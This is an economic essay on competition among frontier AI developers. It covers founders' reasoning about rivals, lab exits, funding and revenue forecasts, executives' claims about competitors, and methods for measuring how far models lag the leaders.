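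Safe Superintelligence is the one company that publicly presents paying little attention to rivals as a strength. Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to help found OpenAI, left OpenAI in 2024 and started the company a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The Chinese AI news service 机器之心 writes in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) that the company has one goal and one product and does not try to release models before its competitors do. The company published no research in its first two years. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

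This is a choice about speed and does not show that Sutskever misjudged the competition.

### Better us than them

Reference group neglect would mean that founders thought "better us than them" without considering that other capable people would think the same, including about the founders themselves. Altman's email fits this pattern because he presents the choice as one between Google and someone else, and does not mention that a third group might one day prefer someone other than OpenAI.

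Musk's remark about a third option is more telling, because Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer 01.AI were starting up around the same time, in 2023. He may have meant that xAI would differ in kind from the two American leaders, and he could hardly have known about all the others. But if he was counting competitors, he left out those that were about to enter.

A new company can raise the overall risk of disaster even if its founders are right that they are more careful than the company they left. Suppose one developer working alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A newcomer is half as dangerous, but competition makes both of them rush, which multiplies their risks by 1.5, to 30 per cent for the old developer and 15 per cent for the newcomer. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk rises from 20 to 22.5 per cent.

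Suppose a third company, as careful as the second, makes the same calculation. With three companies in the race, rushing doubles each one's original risk, to 40, 20 and 20 per cent. The third company's 20 per cent is still lower than the overall risk of 22.5 per cent before it entered, so it too can say that it is safer than the field it is joining. But its entry raises the overall risk again, to almost 27 per cent.

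The founders have a good answer to this objection if another company would have become the third developer anyway. If that company had been as careless as the original developer, the three risks would have been 40, 20 and 40 per cent, or 33 per cent overall, and the careful company's entry would have lowered the overall risk by nearly seven percentage points. The case for entering therefore depends on whether a careful newcomer replaces a careless one or adds to the number of developers. Investors are willing to fund 119 neolabs, so money is not scarce enough for one entrant to keep another out. Experienced researchers are scarcer, and a company that hires them does slow down another company.

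Founders also argue that a developer at the frontier can do safety research on the most capable models and set an example. Anthropic's leaders call this a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good safety practices. Whether or not it works, this is a theory about how rivals respond, so Anthropic's leaders were plainly thinking about their rivals. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws under which OpenAI's board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. This would have guarded against OpenAI's own mistakes, but not against a competitor that OpenAI might inspire.

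The evidence for reference group neglect is therefore moderate for OpenAI in 2015 and weak for later entrants. Anthropic's founders had seen the argument used against OpenAI, where they worked, and anyone founding a laboratory in 2026 can read about dozens of others. If the newest founders are making a mistake about rivals, they are more likely to be overrating themselves by comparison (overplacement) than failing to notice them.

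### Counting the developers near the frontier

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models rated above the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers. In September 2023, only OpenAI had met that standard.

That comparison exaggerates how crowded the frontier had become, because the standard stayed still while the best models improved. LMSYS scores can be turned into the chance that users will prefer one model to another. If Δ is the number of points by which a model trails the leader, users should prefer it in a share

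1 / (1 + 10<sup>Δ/400</sup>)

of comparisons. In November 2024 the leading model scored 1340 and the original GPT-4 scored 1186. Users should therefore have preferred the old GPT-4 only 29 per cent of the time, and a developer could have qualified as one of the 16 with a model hardly better than that.

Fewer developers count as near the frontier if the threshold moves with the leader. One such rule includes a developer if users would prefer its best model to the leader's at least 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic qualified in November 2024. Three Chinese developers (01.AI, Zhipu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models) ranked close behind them and may have qualified too. Meta just missed, at 39.6 per cent.

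The 2026 figures are based on scale and on who leads, because the old GPT-4 standard no longer separates frontier developers from others. *The Warring States Period* lists ten developers that train at scale: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the United States, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, and Mistral in France. Alibaba also belongs on the list. Thinking Machines might be a twelfth, because it released Inkling, a model it trained from scratch.

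| Date | Rule | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | As good as the original GPT-4 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Better than the original GPT-4 | 16 |
| November 2024 | Preferred to the leader at least 40% of the time | 4 to 7 |
| Mid-2026 | Trains general-purpose models at scale | 10 to 12 |
| November 2026 | Roughly level with the best | 2 |

These rows measure different things, so the fall from 16 to about 11 does not mean that the field has shrunk. But the number did rise from one to 16 in little over a year, which is the best evidence in this record that founders could easily have failed to anticipate new competitors. A founder who raised money in mid-2023 and planned for only the existing number of developers with a model as good as GPT-4 would have been wrong by a factor of 16 before the company was two years old. Shipowners could make the same error by overlooking orders still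 to come.

### Who left, and how

Five companies that had set out to train leading models gave up that aim in 2024 or early 2025. Adept is a borderline case, since it never released a model close to the best.

| Company | Founded | Founders came from | Stated reason for entering | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Apple and others | To give Europe its own AI | Turned in 2024 to software that works with other developers' models |
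| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | To give everyone a personalised AI | Google hired the founders and licensed its technology, August 2024 |
| Inflection | 2022 | DeepMind, LinkedIn | To build a personal AI for everyone | Microsoft hired most of the staff and licensed its models, March 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Google, OpenAI | To build AI that can operate any software | Amazon hired its chief executive and others and licensed its technology, June 2024 |
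| 01.AI | 2023 | Google China, venture capital | To build leading models in China | Stopped training its largest models in early 2025 and set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba |

Three of the five left through the same kind of deal, in which a large company licenses the start-up's technology and hires its founders and many of its researchers. The start-up uses the licence fee to pay its investors and carries on with a smaller business. Because nobody buys the start-up, such a deal can escape the review that a takeover would face, though Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger before clearing it.

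These deals removed companies from the field but not their people. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, went on to run a Microsoft division that trains its own models, and Noam Shazeer of Character.AI became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini. Each deal reduces the number of developers by one, but competition may remain just as strong.

Inflection and 01.AI could both build good models, which does not fit well with the idea that their founders misjudged their technical skill. In March 2024 Inflection released a model that, on its own tests, reached 94 per cent of GPT-4's average score, and it made its deal with Microsoft 12 days later. 01.AI ranked just behind the top four developers in November 2024 and gave up its largest models about two months later. Both companies may still have overrated their ability to sell a model, a kind of overplacement that leaderboards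 do not measure.

Misjudging the number of rivals, or how much they would spend, fits better. Character.AI said that many more ready-made models were available than when it started, so it no longer needed to train everything itself. Adept said that its original plan would have required too much focus on raising money. Aleph Alpha's chief executive concluded that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that only the largest companies could afford to keep training the largest models. All four found the field more crowded or more expensive than they had planned for. But these statements were also meant for an audience, and being outspent is a more flattering explanation than being outperformed. Some of the change was also hard to foresee, since Character.AI started a year before ChatGPT came out.

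OpenAI similarly underestimated its costs but survived. In 2015, its founders expected to spend, over the next few years, only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion committed to it. By 2019, Musk had told them they needed billions a year "immediately or forget it", and the company had created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power.

The exits are also consistent with entry having been a rational gamble, because losing did not cost much. In the deals with Inflection and Character.AI, investors reportedly got back more than they had put in. *The Warring States Period* suggests that investors still back neolabs partly because a sale to a large company would limit their losses, since their shares usually entitle them to recover their money before the founders receive anything.

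Suppose investors put $1 billion into a laboratory that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $8 billion and is otherwise worthless. On average, they lose $200 million. If a large company will pay $500 million for the team whenever the laboratory fails, they gain $250 million on average. A founder who knows the odds exactly and expects to fail would then still be right to start.

Selling to a larger company is a less valuable fallback if too many neolabs count on it. Only a handful of companies can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a research team, and they will not buy a hundred teams. If a shortage of money or a disappointing year for AI led many neolabs to seek buyers at once, the price would fall just when their investors needed it. A founder might judge OpenAI and Anthropic accurately but forget how many other founders plan to sell to the same few buyers.

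### Have challengers proved the sceptics wrong?

Newcomers have, however, repeatedly reached the top. OpenAI, which challenged Google, and Anthropic, which challenged OpenAI, now lead. Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rise into the top three within 17 months as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could contest the market. *The Warring States Period* admits that its author, who had expected a few companies to take most of the rewards, "underestimated how aggressively global capital was willing to finance challengers". Leonis Capital's report also treats OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a research laboratory can become an enormous business.

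The record is strong evidence that new entrants could succeed, and entering early was clearly not a commercial mistake. But the record is much weaker evidence about companies entering now. OpenAI and Anthropic both started before 2022, when few others were training large language models. Researchers at Google, their main rival, had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Korinek and Vipra report that the rapid rise of these models surprised both Google Brain and DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic owed part of their lead to Google's oversight, and nobody is likely to overlook language models again. A new laboratory would have to find something else that the incumbents are neglecting, which Silver and Sutskever appear to be trying to do.

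All four companies in the entry table that started in 2023 still train models at scale, but none leads. None of the four founded since then had reached the frontier as of the latest reports, though three of them have had less than two years. xAI's record after its first 17 months is also less encouraging. By mid-2026 its older models had fallen so far behind that its new owner, SpaceX, was renting spare computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A new model then brought it back into contention. *The Warring States Period* concludes that the barriers to entry have not fallen. The American challengers that recovered in 2026 were Meta and SpaceX, which have other businesses to pay for repeated attempts.

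Thinking Machines is a direct comparison, since it also took 17 months from its launch to release its first model, Inkling. Inkling did not reach the top three. Constantin (2026) reported in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the company admitted it was not the best model available. According to 董 in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the company's own benchmark figures put Inkling behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models and some Chinese ones. Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek's V3, and its later training used data from one of Moonshot's models. Borrowing like this helps a newcomer build a respectable model faster, but every other newcomer can borrow the same things.

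Thinking Machines may not have needed to win the frontier AI race. Its stated mission is "to build AI that extends human will and judgment", and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) presents the model as something for customers to adapt. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft also sell ways of adapting models, so Thinking Machines has rivals in this market too. It also competes with other companies for staff. Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November 2026, some for Meta.

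The sixteen companies in the two tables are too few to yield a success rate, and the sample is biased towards companies that people remember because they did well or sold for a lot of money. A laboratory that raised $30 million in 2022, trained one mediocre model and closed would appear in neither table. The exits are also not independent, since three happened within five months and the later sellers could copy the earlier ones. Leonis Capital's 119 neolabs will make a better sample, because someone listed them before their results were known. If six of them eventually reach the frontier, each will look like evidence that challengers can succeed, although only 5 per cent of the sample will have done so.

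## Funding rounds and spending plans: do the forecasts add up?

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The two companies sell similar products to many of the same customers, so both prices can be right only if the market becomes very large. Reported revenue plans for 2027 are compatible if spending on AI roughly doubles in a year. The forecasts for 2030 require a far larger market than analysts expected when the boom began.

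### Who pays for entry

Private investors paid for most of the growth in 2025 and early 2026. The largest rounds went to companies that already sold models, but others raised billions before they had a product.

| Company | Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | No |
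| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | No |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Nearly $1 trillion | Yes |

Fortune (2026) described demand for Anthropic's May round as so intense that people worried about dubious schemes exploiting investors' fear of missing out.

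Developers then raised even larger sums on the stock market. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic a record $81.3 billion in November. Chinese developers have also raised money, including $4 billion for Zhipu from a share sale and more than $7 billion for DeepSeek, according to *The Warring States Period*. Google, which can pay for Gemini out of its other businesses, announced plans to raise a further $80 billion for AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) cited this as a reason Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting".

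Chip and cloud companies invest in developers that are also their customers. Google, Nvidia and others agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. If the chip maker could not have sold those chips to anyone else, it has risked only $4 billion for a $10 billion stake. It can then afford to back several rivals even if it expects most of them to fail. The argument is much weaker during a shortage, because other customers would have paid full price for the same chips.

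Developers even help fund their rivals' efforts to catch up. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and Google's parent company pays SpaceX another $920 million a month. SpaceX can spend this combined income of about $26 billion a year on training models to compete with both of them.

These sums are small compared with the spending they support. *The Warring States Period* puts annual investment in AI infrastructure at around $1 trillion, nearly six times the $175 billion a year that AI was bringing in by mid-2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic alone has committed to about $800 billion of computing power over the coming years and had $131 billion on hand before its share sale.

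### Why investors back several rivals

Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into each of five developers, expecting one stake to grow to $80 billion and the other four to become worthless. If that happens, the investor makes $30 billion overall. It can invest this way without knowing which developer will win, and even while believing that the field is badly overcrowded. Investors' willingness to fund so many competitors is therefore poor evidence that they have overlooked the competition.

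Spreading money across rivals protects an investor against picking the wrong company, but not against a market that turns out smaller than expected. If the stake in the winning company grows to only $40 billion, the investor in the example loses $10 billion.

One success can repay an investor for four failures, but the public has no such protection against accidents. If each of the five developers has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9 per cent a year. If one developer causes a disaster, the other four cannot undo the harm by being safe. The investor loses at most the $10 billion it put into that developer, however great the damage to everybody else.

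Insurance might make developers pay for some of this risk in advance. But Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus on the risks to the public (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

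### Adding up the revenue plans

The developers' revenue forecasts can all be right only if they add up to no more than the size of the market. Checking this requires forecasts for the same year, and 2027 is the best available year for OpenAI and Anthropic.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* reports a projection of $105 billion in OpenAI revenue by 2027 but calls the figure unverified. Anthropic's internal forecasts were reportedly for $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. If its revenue grew to that level at a steady rate from about $52 billion in 2026, it would earn roughly $100 billion in 2027. Goldman Sachs forecasts $136 billion for that year, according to 凤凰网's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times. Goldman helped lead Anthropic's share sale, so it had an incentive to be optimistic.

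*The Warring States Period* gives an illustrative case in which AI revenue grows from $175 billion to $2 trillion in five years. At a steady 63 per cent a year, revenue would be $285 billion in 2027.

| Revenue in 2027 | Anthropic's own path | Goldman's forecast | Goldman's forecast, OpenAI's sales counted gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $105 billion | $105 billion | $147 billion |
| Anthropic | $100 billion | $136 billion | $136 billion |
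| Total | $205 billion | $241 billion | $283 billion |
| Share of a $285 billion market | 72% | 85% | 99% |

The last column allows for a difference in accounting. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $30, the developer can report gross revenue of $100 or net revenue of $70. Anthropic reports gross revenue for sales through partners, while OpenAI reports net revenue. In September, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at nearly $70 billion, when the company's own figure was approaching $50 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) says the Financial Times traced the higher number to investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. If accounting explains the whole gap, OpenAI's net figures need to rise by 40 per cent to be comparable with Anthropic's. This adjustment is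 uncertain because The Information traced the $70 billion to a single investor's estimate.

None of the three totals exceeds $285 billion, but they leave very little for anyone else. Goldman's forecast leaves $44 billion for Google, Meta, SpaceX, Mistral, every Chinese developer and all the companies that sell AI applications. Some revenue can be counted twice without making the forecasts inconsistent. If an application company collects $100 from a customer and pays $60 of it to Anthropic, the two companies' revenues add up to $160, but a market estimate that counts only the customer's payment includes $100.

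The forecasts would add up if the market grew faster. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion, or 57 per cent of the $175 billion market. For them to reach their 2027 totals without taking a larger share, the market would have to grow by 105 to 140 per cent in a year, to between $360 billion and $420 billion. That is plausible, since Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Mowshowitz considered that disappointing.

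The forecasts for 2030 are harder to reconcile. Goldman expects Anthropic to take in $685 billion that year. In June 2023 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the entire generative AI market would reach $1.3 trillion by 2032, with almost half going on hardware and rented computing power. That left about $660 billion for everything else, less than Goldman expects Anthropic alone to take in in 2030. On the faster path to $2 trillion, the market would be worth $1.2 trillion in 2030 and Anthropic would have 56 per cent of it.

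However, past forecasts have been a poor guide to this market. In early 2025, OpenAI reportedly projected revenue of $129 billion for 2029, up from less than $4 billion in 2024. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called this "fantasy". If revenue had grown at a constant rate between those two figures, it would have reached about $16 billion in 2026, but OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of that year alone.

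Developers can also ensure their forecasts pass the test by choosing a large enough market. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was pitching investors a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. SpaceX had claimed $28.5 trillion, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). Even Goldman's 2030 forecast is only 2.3 per cent of Anthropic's figure. A potential market includes everything customers might conceivably buy, so it is not a forecast of what they will spend.

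If the developers' forecasts did add up to more than the market, at least one developer must have expected too much, but the total would not show which one. It would be evidence of competitor neglect only if the developers had accepted the same market forecast. Otherwise, they might have overestimated demand. The 2027 figures do not establish either error, but they do show that OpenAI and Anthropic could both meet their targets in a slower-growing market only if nearly all their other rivals did badly.

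### Revenue, losses and falling prices

OpenAI's results late in 2026 were below its plans. In October it told investors that annualised revenue would reach at least $70 billion by year-end. The Wall Street Journal reported that the figure was about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

How fast OpenAI must grow to meet its 2027 plan depends heavily on its annualised revenue at the start of the year. If that revenue starts at $70 billion and grows steadily, it must slightly more than double, to $150 billion, for OpenAI to take in $105 billion over the year. If it starts at $50 billion, it must nearly quadruple, to $190 billion.

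In the third quarter OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. According to unverified figures from EconoTimes, it will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of 11 per cent of revenue in the same quarter, but Goldman expects it to lose $40.4 billion in 2027 as it buys more computing power. Goldman does not expect it to generate cash over a full year until 2030.

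Losses alone do not show whether an investment is sound, and outsiders disagree widely about what these companies are worth. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of the valuation at which investors bought shares.

Because prices are falling, each developer's plan depends heavily on its rivals. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a developer matches the leader's model four months late, the cost of the same ability will already have fallen by more than half. If prices follow costs, a developer whose forecast relies on today's prices is assuming that it will keep producing models its rivals cannot yet match.

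If Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues' preliminary estimate is right, price cuts bring in little extra revenue, so most of the growth in these plans would have to come from new abilities that customers will pay extra for. A developer may correctly predict such abilities and still overestimate how long it will be the only one offering them.

### What Anthropic tells investors about competition

In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies must publish before they first sell shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. Nolan reported that these include the usual warnings about competition and a much rarer one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

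Anthropic therefore must know that it has strong competitors. But its warnings that rivals may overtake it are weak evidence of how much it accounts for them in its spending plans. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its models do the research that produces better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Such a specific condition for survival is unlikely to be a formality. It suggests that Anthropic thinks a lead in automated research could be decisive, which is a reason to hurry in the race models. It is also a sales pitch, since investors who believe it will expect an enormous prize for the winner.

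Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it wants any restraint other than admitting outside evaluators to apply to the whole industry. A company that ignored its rivals would have no reason to make its restraint depend on theirs.

### The fear of spending too little

Some executives have said that the industry may be building too much but that they intend to keep building. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, because Google could use surplus data centres for its other services. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta would be worse off if it built too slowly and superintelligence arrived early.

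Suppose, to use invented figures, that a data centre costs $100 billion and earns $500 billion if demand for AI takes off, but nothing otherwise. It is worth building if the chance of a takeoff is above 20 per cent. But if every rival builds one too, the extra capacity may push prices down until each earns only $200 billion, and the chance then has to be above 50 per cent. A company that expects a 30 per cent chance and forgets that its rivals are making the same calculation will build when it should not. Greenwood and Hanson found a similar error among shipowners.

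A company may be right to build even after counting its rivals' data centres. If it would lose $300 billion of existing business by being the only one without enough capacity, building is again worth $500 billion to it when demand takes off, and the threshold returns to 20 per cent. Zuckerberg makes a similar argument. He fears being left behind by competitors, which suggests he is not neglecting them, though he could still be overestimating how quickly they will advance.

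Pichai's argument applies best to companies with other uses for their computers. SpaceX found another use by renting computers to Anthropic and Google, but it could not count on those rentals if demand fell short for everyone at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have no large business outside AI that could use surplus computers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in early 2026 that a developer could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for growth that arrived just a year late. The $800 billion that Anthropic has since committed suggests that he also considers too little capacity a serious danger.

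## What developers say and believe about their rivals

Leaders of AI companies have often talked about their rivals, and hardly any of what they have said suggests that they ignore one another. Enough time has passed to check some of these statements. Some leaders expected a rival to take longer to catch up than it did, and others overrated a rival, usually just after it had surprised them. They also had other reasons to speak, such as recruiting staff, raising money and lobbying governments, so their mistaken statements don't always reflect what they believed.

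### Claims that underrated rivals

In June 2023 an investor in Delhi asked Sam Altman whether a small Indian team with about $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman said it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that the team should try anyway, according to The Federal.

Altman's claim was literally true, since no company is known to have reached the frontier on $10 million. DeepSeek's $5 million training run is no exception, because the company grew out of a hedge fund that already owned about 10,000 advanced chips. But 16 better-funded developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 by late 2024. Altman may still have foreseen them, since he was asked only about small teams and had an obvious interest in discouraging competitors.

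On a later visit to India in February 2025, Altman said the remark had perhaps been taken out of context. According to Storyboard18, he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, but he now called it "doable" to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Mark Zuckerberg was more clearly mistaken when he wrote in July 2024 that he expected Meta's Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scores about 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six weeks earlier, scores about 142. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models when Zuckerberg made his forecast, at 130. Maverick would therefore have been competitive in July 2024, but its rivals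 had improved their models by the time it came out.

### Alarms that overrated rivals

In December 2018 Elon Musk emailed OpenAI's leaders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI had a 0 per cent chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google. Yet Korinek and Vipra consider OpenAI the leader in language models from the release of GPT-1, six months before that email. OpenAI raised far more money afterwards, including $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, so Musk may have been right that it needed more resources. But his forecast of zero ruled out the possibility that Google would overlook language models, as it then did.

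Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because they feared that chatbots would replace Google's search engine. Google's search advertising revenue instead rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. The managers were right that Google had fallen behind in language models, and the company did not top the LMSYS leaderboard until August 2024.

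In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher, giving a personal opinion rather than the company's, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage and that open models were overtaking both. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, later combined four benchmarks into a single score, on which Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, got 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024. The researcher was right that leads would be short but greatly overestimated how far open models had already caught up.

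OpenAI declared its own code red on 1 December 2025, when Altman sent staff a memo telling them to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro two weeks earlier. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5 and GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, at 149.7. Ten days after the memo, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7. A company can't train a flagship model in ten days, so OpenAI must have done most of the catching up before the memo. By Epoch's scores, Altman overrated Google's lead. But he was also worried about losing customers, and Google's chatbot was gaining users quickly.

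OpenAI's later success doesn't prove that Altman was wrong to worry, because the extra effort that followed his warning may have kept customers from leaving. By late 2026, however, Anthropic rather than Google had caught up with OpenAI.

### The DeepSeek episode

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025, both with open weights. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether developers would need fewer chips. Meta reportedly set up several "war rooms" to study how DeepSeek had built its models.

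DeepSeek's gap with OpenAI varied by model. SemiAnalysis scores V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, at 95.5. R1 was closer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 130 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model in September 2024.

Dario Amodei wrote at the end of January that DeepSeek had produced a model close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. That lag is about right for V3 but too long for R1. Amodei was arguing for strict limits on chip exports to China, which many people thought DeepSeek's success had discredited, so a long lag helped his case.

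Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep making better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years. That forecast has held up well. In March 2025 OpenAI went further and told the US government that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The lead was not wide, but measurements disagree on whether it was narrowing. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, lagged by an average of three months up to October 2025, and later put the lag at four months for early 2026. In Raschka's data, however, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 64 for its Kimi K3.1 Pro.

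In the same letter, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work, and a shrinking lead made both requests sound more urgent. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wanted to sell more chips in China, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind.

### How long a lead lasts

Leads among the top American developers have become very short. For about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other model clearly matched it. By Epoch AI's scores, Google took the lead from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, lost it 23 days later, regained it on 19 February 2026 and lost it again 14 days later. The gaps in the last three changes were about one point or less, well within the margin of error, so the two companies were effectively level.

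Epoch AI's index allows for the fact that some benchmarks are harder than others and that few models have taken all of them. It assumes that a model with capability C will score, on a benchmark of difficulty D,

1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>),

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Epoch AI then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

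Analysts usually convert a gap in scores into a time lag by finding when the leaders first reached the follower's present score. They can also estimate when the follower will reach the leaders' present score, but that requires a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) did both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The table adds Raschka's figure for the same model.

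| Method | How far behind Kimi K3 was |
|---|---|
| Backward, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Backward, Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| Backward, Epoch AI's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward, Epoch AI's index, fitted trends | 6.1 months |
| Forward, Moonshot's trend to the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 8.6 months |
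| Forward, Chinese trend to the same level | 11 months |

An executive could truthfully tell staff that Moonshot was six weeks behind or nearly a year behind, depending on whether they used Epoch AI's index or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's because coding and agent tasks make up 58 per cent of the latter, which also does not adjust for benchmark difficulty. However, Epoch AI's score for Kimi K3 was preliminary.

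A model's measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. If a developer releases a model every 90 days, and each is 60 days behind on release, its average lag is 105 days. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, which tends to give a longer lag than measuring it only at release.

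Epoch AI also counts an open model as having caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better. If it required the open model to have the higher score, its estimate for early 2026 would rise from four months to six. For Chinese models, including closed ones, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one. How many months that gap in scores represents depends on how fast scores are rising.

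Followers may look closer than they are because developers can train for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

Forecasts of when the gap will close are even less reliable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. It found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, but that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, scaling01 found that the Chinese and American trends on Epoch AI's index never meet.

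### Models that rivals cannot see

All of these estimates compare released models. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which ranked first on Epoch AI's index with a score of 157.7. But Anthropic's employees had been able to use Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates its score at 161, but cautions that the employees' version may have been different. Anthropic may therefore already have been ahead when OpenAI took first place, unless OpenAI also had a better unreleased model.

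The true lag is the public lag, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. For example, if the public lag is 64 days, and the leader held its model for 42 days before release while the follower held its own for 10, the true lag is 96 days.

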